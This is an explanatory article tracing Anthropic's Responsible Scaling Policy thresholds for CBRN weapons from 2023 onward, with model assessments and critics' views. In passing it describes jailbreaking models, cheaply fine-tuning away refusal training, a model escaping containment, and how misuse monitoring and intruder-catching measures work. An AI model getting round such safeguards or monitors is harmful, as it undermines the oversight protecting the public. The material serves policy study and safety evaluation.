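# Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 capability thresholds across versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy

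## What the policy is and how a threshold triggers safeguards

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. It calls for stronger safeguards on models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since.

The policy covers only catastrophic risks. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) described these as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, that would not have happened without it. Such harm could come from people deliberately misusing a model or from a model acting on its own in ways its designers never intended. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons fall under misuse, and Anthropic began its misuse testing with biological weapons. The policy's best-known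 thresholds for these weapons were not named CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 until March 2025.

### Who can change it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's risk assessments. This rule has hardly changed since 2023 and remains in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Certain other decisions, such as the choice of outside reviewers for those assessments, require the Trust's agreement, but under the amendment rule it is only consulted and has no veto over the wording of a threshold.

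"Voluntary" here means that Anthropic wrote the thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and can change them by a board vote. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that now require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic responds to those rules mainly in separate documents, so the RSP's CBRN thresholds are not legal thresholds, though the RSP may help satisfy some legal requirements.

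Anthropic has also always kept some room to loosen the policy's terms. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to relax them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says in a footnote that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

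Most of the checks on compliance are internal. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were right. After the first year Anthropic disclosed several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and no outside body assessed that judgment.

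The versions took effect on these dates:

- Version 1.0: 19 September 2023
- Version 2.0: 15 October 2024
- Version 2.1: 31 March 2025
- Version 2.2: 14 May 2025
- Version 3.0: 24 February 2026
- Version 3.1: 2 April 2026
- Version 3.2: 29 April 2026
- Version 3.3: 26 May 2026
- Version 3.4: 8 July 2026

Anthropic's policy page, which the company last updated on 2 December 2026, still has version 3.4 as the newest.

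### The if-then structure

People who work on AI governance call this kind of promise an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general pattern: if a model has capability X, the developer must have certain risk mitigations in place. Such commitments are attractive because they let a company prepare for dangerous abilities that no model yet has, without slowing work on models that lack them.

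In version 2.2, a capability threshold determines when protections must increase, and the required safeguards set the standard they must meet. Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, specified in advance, at which risk would increase meaningfully if the existing safeguards stayed the same, so the company needs to move to a higher standard.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, because its abilities can't be measured directly. Version 2.2 therefore sets out an assessment in stages. Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if it has had either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. A model that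 meets neither criterion needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asks for it.

A model above either mark gets a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic must show that the model is still far from the threshold. Anthropic must set out the plausible threat models, which specify who might cause harm, how, and where a model would help them. It must run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills from the model. It must also forecast, informally, how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the case is good enough.

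If Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has the capability a threshold describes, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold. This is probably the most important rule in the policy. A footnote in version 2.2 describes a possible "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot exclude the risk to its own satisfaction. Applying stronger safeguards to a model therefore does not mean that the model has the capability.

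Under version 2.2, if the required safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may first use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or handing a sensitive subject to a weaker model. If no interim measure is adequate, it must withdraw the model from use or, if the weakness is in security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It must also pause training any model of comparable or greater ability until the required security is in place. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely because interim measures would usually be available.

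The description above applies to the policy up to 2025. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has still paired thresholds with mitigations in a table, but it now divides the mitigations into its own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. Those standards become stricter as the material becomes more dangerous, from little more than ordinary good practice for a harmless microbe to sealed rooms and protective suits for the deadliest viruses.

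Anthropic's September 2023 announcement outlined the scale. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as a model that could give instructions for a biological weapon, but whose instructions were too unreliable to be useful or contained only information a search engine could find. Claude appeared to be at ASL-2 at the time. ASL-3 covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and higher levels for later.

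Anthropic conceded from the start that the comparison with laboratories does not hold at the top of the scale. The higher ASLs apply to systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels apply to pathogens that people have already studied. Anthropic therefore likened the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and said it would define each level by the time its models reached the one below.

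The meaning of "ASL-3" has narrowed across versions of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic used the term mainly for a set of safety measures but also, for convenience, for a model that needed them. Since version 2.0, it has referred only to the safeguards. In the current policy, Anthropic uses ASLs more narrowly still, to describe the protections around existing models. It no longer lists controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid.

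### Misuse by users and theft of the weights

Someone can misuse a model's dangerous abilities by using the model through Anthropic's own products or by stealing it. Version 1.0 called these "deployment risks" and "containment risks", and containment risks also included a model escaping by itself. Since version 2.0, each ASL has had a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. The two tiers compare roughly as follows in version 2.2.

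| Tier | Deployment Standard: misuse | Security Standard: theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, an enforced usage policy, channels for reporting flaws | Likely to stop most opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Several layers of defence that hold against persistent attempts at misuse, testing by people who try to break them, quick repair of any breach | Strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not against states that specifically target Anthropic |

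The two standards need different engineering, and success at one does not make up for failure at the other. Filters on a chat product do not stop a thief who has copied the weights, because the thief can run the model on other machines without the filters. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help much either. In 2023 Anthropic considered it almost certain that an attacker could remove such training by fine-tuning the model, for less than one per cent of its original training cost. Even perfect security does not protect against a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests and requires only an account and the right text.

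This is also why Anthropic tests versions of a model without the safety training when it assesses whether the model has reached a threshold. These tests measure what the model knows and can do. Later, when the company judges its safeguards, it considers whether the released product would refuse.

A threshold does not always require both the Security Standard and the Deployment Standard. In version 2.2, the lower of the two thresholds for automated AI research requires the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. CBRN-3 requires both because an attacker could either steal the model's weights or misuse the deployed model.

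### Uplift and baseline

A search engine or a university library can also help someone who wants to build a weapon, so the useful question is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. That difference is called uplift, and the resources available without the model are the baseline. Version 1.0 already suggested measuring uplift by dividing people with about the same expertise as real attackers into two groups, giving one group the model, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

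Suppose 100 people without specialist training attempt a difficult laboratory task. Fifty have search engines and textbooks, and 5 of them succeed (10 per cent). The other fifty have the same resources plus the model, and 15 succeed (30 per cent). The uplift is 20 percentage points, which triples the success rate.

If the first group also had a rival company's chatbot and 12 of them succeeded (24 per cent), the uplift would fall to 6 points, or a factor of 1.25, even though the model had not changed. If every developer measured its models against everyone else's latest products, each new release might add only a little, and none would ever look dangerous, however capable models had become overall.

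Anthropic saw this problem in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". The baseline could still shift for other reasons. For example, if defences against biological attack improved, a model that had needed ASL-3 protection might later need only ASL-2. By version 2.2, the baseline for CBRN-3 was the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Volunteers in a trial today have today's internet, so an experimenter has to reconstruct the older one or estimate the difference.

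### The four parts of a threshold

No tester could apply a threshold defined only as "the model can help people make weapons of mass destruction," because it doesn't specify who gets the help, how much help counts, what the help is compared with, or what harm it leads toward.

How much a model helps can depend greatly on who is using it. Clear explanations of standard laboratory methods might greatly help someone with an undergraduate science degree. Experts in a state weapons programme already know these methods, and would gain only from a model that could solve problems they could not.

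Anthropic has had the most trouble defining how much help counts. Its thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "substantially", which don't specify whether the increase is relative or absolute. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100 triples the success rate, as in the example above, but adds only two percentage points. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific CBRN threshold. It kept a confidential list of particular capabilities of concern, which it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Outsiders cannot determine the exact threshold from the published sentence alone.

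The baseline for comparison includes a date and a list of permitted resources. If a threshold omits either, its meaning can change as ordinary tools improve, even if its wording stays the same.

Finally, thresholds can differ in the scale of harm they cover and in how far the model's help must go. A threshold might cover any chemical or biological weapon, or only one that could kill thousands of people. It might count help with making a weapon, or only help that carries someone all the way through to using it. A model that is good at one early step but useless at the later ones would cross a threshold that counts help with making a weapon, but fall well short of one that requires help through to its use.

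## September 2023: the misuse trigger in version 1.0

Anthropic was testing whether its models could help with biological weapons before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy. Over about six months in 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of its model, a practice known as red teaming. They used a private interface without the public products' monitoring and filters, and they learned to jailbreak the model.

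Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) reported that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. It did so rarely in most of the areas the experts studied but often in a few, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone and do some things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were small but growing fairly fast, and it worried that the danger could become real in two to three years. It did not publish the detailed results because it considered them too sensitive.

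The experts also found that causing harm usually requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer proves little. Anthropic therefore wanted to measure repeatedly how much faster a person could progress towards harm with a model than with a search engine. Two months later, it added a similar comparison to its policy.

### The wording of the trigger

Version 1.0 had a general misuse trigger rather than a separate threshold for CBRN weapons. The trigger was one of two ways for a model to qualify for ASL-3. A model met it if access to the model "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Anthropic listed three ways this could happen: "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack".

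A model could meet the misuse trigger in version 1.0 by putting a known attack within reach of more people, making it cheaper for people who could already carry it out, or enabling an attack that nobody could have carried out before. The policy did not specify a type of weapon for any of these, and Anthropic meant the trigger to cover cyberattacks as well as CBRN threats.

The misuse trigger covered only harm on the scale the policy generally used for a catastrophe (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), with the model as a direct cause. It excluded slower social harms in which AI plays only an indirect part.

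The baseline was "today's" level of risk, meaning the risk from people who have search engines and textbooks. But in the footnote that excludes rival companies' models, Anthropic also allowed the baseline to move if dangerous information became easier to find, which does not fit well with the main text. If someone had posted a dangerous method on a public website in 2024, a model that explained it would add little to what people could find in 2024, the baseline the footnote suggests, but a good deal to what they could find in September 2023, the baseline the main text suggests.

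Anthropic expected the risk to rise first from non-state attackers, including hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies. It left states, and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, to higher ASLs. Helping a government weapons programme would therefore not, by itself, have meant that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Under the last qualifier, a model counted as dangerous if it already had the ability or could gain it through further work costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. Such work included fine-tuning, better prompts and connecting the model to tools. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic would have had to consider what someone could get it to do by spending just under $1 million more. The rule applied at every stage of training, including before the model had learned to refuse harmful requests.

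### A plan in place of a test

The other route to ASL-3 was autonomy, for which Anthropic set a numerical threshold. It listed five sample tasks, each taking a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a program that spreads itself across poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the trigger if it passed at least half of the tasks, meaning at least three of the five. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders, but a tester could still run them and determine whether a model had reached the trigger.

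For misuse, Anthropic had only a plan of work, with three steps for each domain:

1. Define the threat models: which actors might attempt what kind of attack, by what method, and with what likelihood and consequences.
2. Work out which new abilities in a model would raise the risk of those attacks past an unacceptable level.
3. Find measurable signs that a model has those abilities or will gain them as it grows, and build tests for them.

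Anthropic began with biology, through a written report and a series of workshops with biosecurity experts. It did not publish this early work, but offered to share what it safely could with others facing similar decisions. It acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer", including which threat models are right and how large an increase in risk matters. The word "substantially" therefore had no set value, and Anthropic had committed to act at a threshold it did not yet know how to identify.

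The trigger described a level of risk rather than an ability, so a number alone would not have fixed it. Taken literally, it required Anthropic to estimate how likely a mass-casualty attack was with the model and without it. Those likelihoods depend on how many people want to commit an attack, what materials they can get and how good the defences are, and nobody can learn any of this by testing a model. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the trigger with a CBRN threshold that refers to the attacker's technical background.

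### What a model over the line would have needed

The requirements were much more specific than the trigger. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also had to restrict knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it.

Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, world-class experts had to attack the finished system and fail to extract anything that would significantly help a catastrophic attack. Anthropic expected this red teaming to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. In its announcement, it stressed that the model had to pass the red teaming, not merely undergo it. The policy also required Anthropic to detect misuse automatically, fix newly found jailbreaks promptly and store all inputs and outputs for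 at least 30 days. Anthropic noted that a model with openly released weights might never pass the red teaming.

If these measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause. It even promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

### The sixfold buffer

To avoid training a model past a danger point between two tests, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and to design the tests to trigger about sixfold below the level of real concern.

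Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and the tests don't trigger. The next test, at 396 units, does trigger, when the model is still a factor of about 1.5 below the danger point. Training can continue within that margin while staff finish the tests. With a fourfold buffer, the danger point would be at 400 units, leaving almost no margin. With a threefold buffer, it would be at 300 units, and the model would have passed it before the second test.

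Compute does not measure the gains from finding better ways to fine-tune and prompt a finished model, so Anthropic added a test every three months.

The arithmetic works only if the trigger sits at a sixth of the dangerous level. Placing it there requires knowing which test score corresponds to real danger and how scores rise with compute, and Anthropic had established neither for biological misuse.

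A triggered test did not automatically lead to ASL-3. If the safeguards were already in place, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and conduct its own investigation, which would determine what happened next. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to the danger level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

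### An early guess at ASL-4

Anthropic thought it was too early to define ASL-4 but offered a guess. For misuse, the level might begin once AI became "the primary source of national security risk" in an important field such as biological weapons or hacking, whereas at ASL-3 it would only contribute significantly to the risk. Another possible sign was that releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. Anthropic envisioned security that would make model theft prohibitively costly even for a state with the help of many employees. It warned that the final version of ASL-4 would probably look very different.

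Along with this guess, Anthropic committed to defining the ASL-4 capabilities, and tests for their warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In practice, if a model triggered the ASL-3 tests during training, Anthropic had to have these ready before training it further. The commitment mattered because ASL-3 safeguards are also adequate only up to some level of capability, and a company that has not worked out that level can pass it without noticing. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025.

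### Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

When version 1.0 came out, Anthropic placed its leading model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because most of the model's information on catastrophic misuse added little to what a search engine provides, and the rest was too unreliable to raise the danger much. Anthropic had run biological tests on a similar model and reported only that it was "strictly below ASL-3". Anthropic also saw a real risk that the next generation of models would reach ASL-3.

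The next generation arrived in March 2024, and its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, went through the first full round of tests. In Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the company explained that its experts could not define strict pass or fail criteria for misuse with much confidence. It therefore set a low bar, and a model that cleared it would prompt a closer look by experts. Either of two results would have been enough:

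- People below expert level answered a set of advanced questions relevant to biological weapons with over 25 per cent better accuracy when they had the model than when they had only Google.
- The model improved by 25 per cent over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biological questions, one on harmful knowledge and one on design.

Claude 3 Opus did not reach either threshold. In the human trial, people who used the model without its safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than people with only internet search. With its safeguards, the model made no difference to accuracy or speed. On the automated tests, Opus beat Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice set, though by less than the trigger required, and did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental questions about design. Anthropic suspected that its testers had not drawn out everything the model could do. Its outside experts agreed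 that the model had not reached the thresholds, and Anthropic classified it as ASL-2.

This is decent evidence that Opus gave a novice little help with answering questions, but weaker evidence about anything else, since making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Anthropic doesn't state in the card how large the "minor uplift" was, how many people took part, or whether 25 per cent means a relative increase or percentage points. If the Google group had answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, the threshold would be 50 per cent for a relative increase and 65 per cent for an increase in percentage points.

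A different weakness of the comparison with Claude 2.1 is that Claude 2.1 is not the policy's baseline. If Anthropic had kept comparing each model with the one before, a series of models that each improved by 20 per cent would never have triggered the test, even though the score would have roughly doubled after four steps. The comparison with Google avoids this problem and was probably the more important of the two. Anthropic said it was increasingly confident in such human trials.

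The trigger also covered cyberattacks, and Opus scored 30 per cent on one task that involved finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's advisers read the transcripts and were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints. The model failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that the results as a whole "do not comprehensively rule out risk", and planned to define its biological threshold more tightly.

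Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June 2024. It outperformed Opus but had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute at which the policy required a full assessment. Anthropic still ran automated tests of CBRN knowledge and measured how much the model helped non-experts with CBRN-related tasks, according to its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. If a result had passed a preset "threshold of concern", the Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of the testing teams and outside specialists would have met to decide whether the model needed more testing or stronger safeguards. The UK's AI Safety Institute also tested a nearly final version.

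Anthropic found the model more capable than Opus in areas relevant to these risks, but no result exceeded its thresholds, and it again settled on ASL-2. It published neither the CBRN scores nor the thresholds, so outsiders could check even less than for Opus. It also warned that the results might understate the model's ability, because safety training may make a model hedge its answers even when it does not refuse.

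### Were the risk levels too high?

The most detailed outside criticism came in March 2024 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with the British government's guidance for AI companies. They called the policy a commendable first step and praised its commitment to pause. Their main complaint was that the thresholds were too vague for anyone to verify and probably too high.

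They used risk limits from other dangerous industries as a benchmark. Regulators and industry bodies often set a maximum tolerable frequency for accidents that kill many people. In the survey cited, the limits for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths ranged from one in 10,000 per year to one in 10 billion. They reasoned that if AI has become the "primary source" of biological risk, as in the ASL-4 sketch, the risk from AI must at least equal the risk from everything else. One published estimate put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster on that scale, without AI, above 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the most lenient industrial limit.

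Anderson-Samways and colleagues also objected to defining a threshold relative to a baseline. If other biological risks rose to 10 per cent a year, AI would have to add another 10 per cent before ASL-4 applied. A model could also cross the threshold without changing, if other risks fell. Estimates of the baseline vary, so a less scrupulous company could choose the one that suited it. The group proposed absolute limits instead, with ASL-4 somewhere in the industrial range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower.

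The objection to relative thresholds is strong, and it applies to any policy that compares a model with a moving baseline. The claim that the levels were too high is weaker because the calculation behind it concerns ASL-4, which Anthropic had offered only as a guess, and relies on a very rough estimate of the baseline. The calculation also compares an industrial limit, which normally applies to a plant with its safety systems running, with proposed limits that apply to a model before any safeguards. The policy's thresholds mark where stronger safeguards begin, not how much risk Anthropic was willing to accept.

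The proposed limits would also have been very hard to use. Even with the most lenient figure, ASL-3 would begin when a model added one chance in a million per year. That would raise a baseline of 1 per cent to 1.0001 per cent, a change no trial with human volunteers could detect. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accepted that such low probabilities are hard to measure and suggested adding qualitative thresholds. They called their figures tentative and wanted a government or industry body to set the final ones.

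Anthropic does not seem to have answered them directly, but its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) covered some of the same ground. Anthropic conceded that the original policy was ambiguous in places. It had found that experts reasonably disagreed about which CBRN risks to prioritize and how new abilities might cause harm. Trying to quantify threat models had helped it choose priorities, but it did not adopt a numerical limit on risk. It defended setting test thresholds in advance because this makes it harder to relax standards under commercial pressure, even if the thresholds turn out "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

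An Anthropic employee explained in the online discussion of *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company had two kinds of test. A model that passed a "red-line" test needed the higher safeguards. A "yellow-line" test was easier, so any model that failed it would also fail the red-line test. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had either added stronger safeguards or shown with new tests that the model was below the red line. The 25 per cent bars for Opus served as early warnings in much the same way. Anthropic had still not published a red line for biology.

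### The shortfalls of the first year

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 in October 2024, it listed four ways it had not met the policy's literal requirements. One was finishing a round of tests three days late. Anthropic said the extra time had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

Anthropic had also changed the autonomy tasks without first amending the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. It believed the new tasks better measured the same level of difficulty.

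The other two shortfalls affected what the tests could show. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. Without these techniques, testers may record a lower score than an attacker could achieve, and that error uses up part of the safety buffer. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the buffer was in doubt because nobody had designed the tests to trigger sixfold below the danger level. Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic concluded from the four cases that the policy needed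 more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

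## October 2024: version 2.0 defines the threshold by the attacker's background

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and replaced the broad misuse trigger of 2023 with a threshold for CBRN weapons alone. The new threshold had no number until version 2.1 named it CBRN-3.

The new threshold depends on how much a model helps a particular kind of person, rather than on the likelihood of a catastrophe, as the old trigger did. A company can recruit such people and test them. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model that helped people with little training could greatly increase the number who could cause such damage, and there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

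### Two wordings of one threshold

Anthropic worded the threshold differently in two parts of the policy. The main table defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons", and gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as an example of a basic background. Appendix C defines it as the ability to significantly assist people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons".

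The difference between "and" and "or" can change whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model can reliably help a novice produce a weapon but can't help deploy it, and the novice can't deploy it alone. The model has crossed the threshold under Appendix C, because it significantly assists with producing a weapon, but not under the table, because the novice still can't both produce and deploy one.

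The answer from the table is less clear if the novice has some chance of succeeding without the model. If the model raises the chance of successful production from 10 to 60 per cent and leaves the chance of deployment at 5 per cent, the chance of completing both rises sixfold, from 0.5 to 3 per cent. But 97 attempts in 100 would still fail, and it is unclear from the word "significantly" whether the relative increase or the low absolute chance matters.

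Anthropic described the table as a summary and the appendix as the full definition, so the appendix should probably take precedence. Its wording is also stricter, since more models would meet the threshold. But Anthropic used the table's wording when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet four months later.

### The terms of the comparison

Under Appendix C, testers judge whether a model helps by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to it to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". The attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

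Most of these conditions make the threshold easier to cross. Full access means that the safeguards on the released product don't count towards keeping the model below the threshold. Funding means that attackers don't fail for lack of money. A year is long enough for a person to learn from a model as they would from a tutor, so even slow help counts. But the person without the model also gets a year to search and study, which makes the threshold harder to cross.

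Version 2.0 fixes the baseline at the world of 2023, which resolves the inconsistency in version 1.0 over whether the baseline could change. So a website that appeared in 2024 does not make Claude look less helpful by comparison. Anthropic wanted a fixed baseline so that it could tell how much risk the current generation of models was creating.

Anthropic no longer mentioned its rule against counting other companies' models in the baseline, so it was unclear whether the baseline included OpenAI's GPT-4, which was an online resource in 2023. Anthropic probably did not mean to include it, since the stated aim was to measure the risk from current models.

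### The confidential list and the missing scale of harm

Version 2.0 already has the footnote in which Anthropic says it is uncertain where to set the threshold and mentions its confidential list of CBRN capabilities of concern. The company planned to share the list with government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

In practice, this list may have been the real threshold. There is good reason to keep it secret, because a list of the abilities that would most help a weapon-maker could itself be useful to one. But Anthropic also promised to keep the list updated, so the working threshold could change without the board approval and public changelog required for changes to the policy's text.

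The threshold also has no minimum scale of harm, whereas the 2023 trigger covered only catastrophes. Version 2.0 as a whole still concerns catastrophic risk, but its CBRN threshold, read literally, covers both a crude chemical device that could injure a few people and a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

Version 2.0 moved cyberattacks, which the old trigger had covered, to a list of capabilities to monitor. Anthropic promised to keep assessing whether models could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but set no threshold or required safeguards. It thought that the right level was still unclear and that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make ASL-3 unnecessary. A model that greatly helped hackers could therefore have stayed at ASL-2, though version 1.0 could have required ASL-3 for it.

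### From preset tests to an affirmative case

In version 1.0, Anthropic planned to write tests in advance and act when a model triggered them. Version 2.0 instead required it to argue, for each model that needed full testing, that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. Anthropic borrowed the idea from safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers in high-risk industries use to show that a system is safe enough to operate.

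The argument has the same four parts as in version 2.2: threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasts. Anthropic must argue that the routes to harm it did not test carry no substantial risk. It must also explain why the model scored as it did, and check that the score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test. Testers must at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

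Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model would stay below the threshold for some time after testing, barring surprising advances in the techniques available to a moderately resourced group. This mattered because someone might steal the model, or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, and make it more capable. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer of version 1.0 and did not set another numerical margin.

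If Anthropic cannot show that a model is below the threshold, it must treat the model as over it, which means applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model does not need ASL-4. In October 2024, Anthropic had not yet defined any ASL-4 thresholds to check against. It promised to define these thresholds and test against them before releasing a model that needed ASL-3.

### What ASL-3 required

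A model that crosses the CBRN threshold must meet both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. Under the Deployment Standard, vetted users may get a version with fewer safeguards if other controls provide the same assurance.

Version 2.0 somewhat loosened the red-teaming requirement for products open to everyone. Under version 1.0, the experts had to fail to extract anything significantly helpful, whereas version 2.0 requires that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm. An occasional leak does not necessarily break the standard if Anthropic catches it soon enough. Anthropic did not set a pass mark because the right level depends on how good its monitoring and repairs are.

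The threshold's baseline is fixed at 2023, but red teamers testing the safeguards compare the model's help with "other available tools", so their baseline can move as those tools improve.

The Security Standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. This reasoning fits a threshold defined by attackers with basic technical backgrounds.

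Both standards describe results and mostly leave the means open. Anthropic published its intended means separately, in what it called "non-binding descriptions". For deployment, it planned automated classifiers to screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks. The monitoring might use a small model to scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a larger model. For security, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, and to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

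### Was the rewrite weaker?

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced". Several critics objected to this flexibility. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, accepted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that it is hard to specify exact safeguards in advance. But he thought the policy failed the "LeCun test", which a policy passes if it would be good enough even for a company whose leaders did not share Anthropic's concerns. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for doubting that AI poses catastrophic risks.

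With fewer concrete rules, more depends on who decides whether the case for a model is good enough. Stein-Perlman said the procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he wanted strong outside audits. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision before release but do not have to approve it. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body could yet perform such an audit. Someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed, saying that METR's capacity was limited but that the bigger obstacle was whether companies would share access and information.

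A researcher at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer. The researcher had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced, and thought Anthropic was now asking the public to trust the company. The main example was autonomy, where Anthropic had replaced a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks with descriptions such as the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

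The complaint applies less to CBRN weapons, because version 1.0 never had a public number for misuse, and it is easier to test whether a model helps science graduates than whether it substantially increases risk. A participant in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post thought the CBRN threshold was not really weaker, except that it might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups. That exception is important because a terrorist group with several trained specialists has more than a basic background. A model that helped only such a group would not cross the new threshold, though it could have met the old trigger.

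Another critic objected that executives with a commercial interest in releasing a model were now judging an argument instead of a test result. A defender of the policy pointed out that Anthropic had not fully specified its tests in version 1.0 either, and that the executives only approved or rejected a case that staff had already made. The critic conceded both points but still thought the "if" in the if-then commitment had become more subjective. The defender did find one new weakness in the policy. It set no deadline for replacing interim measures with the ASL-3 standards, so Anthropic could use the interim measures more or less indefinitely.

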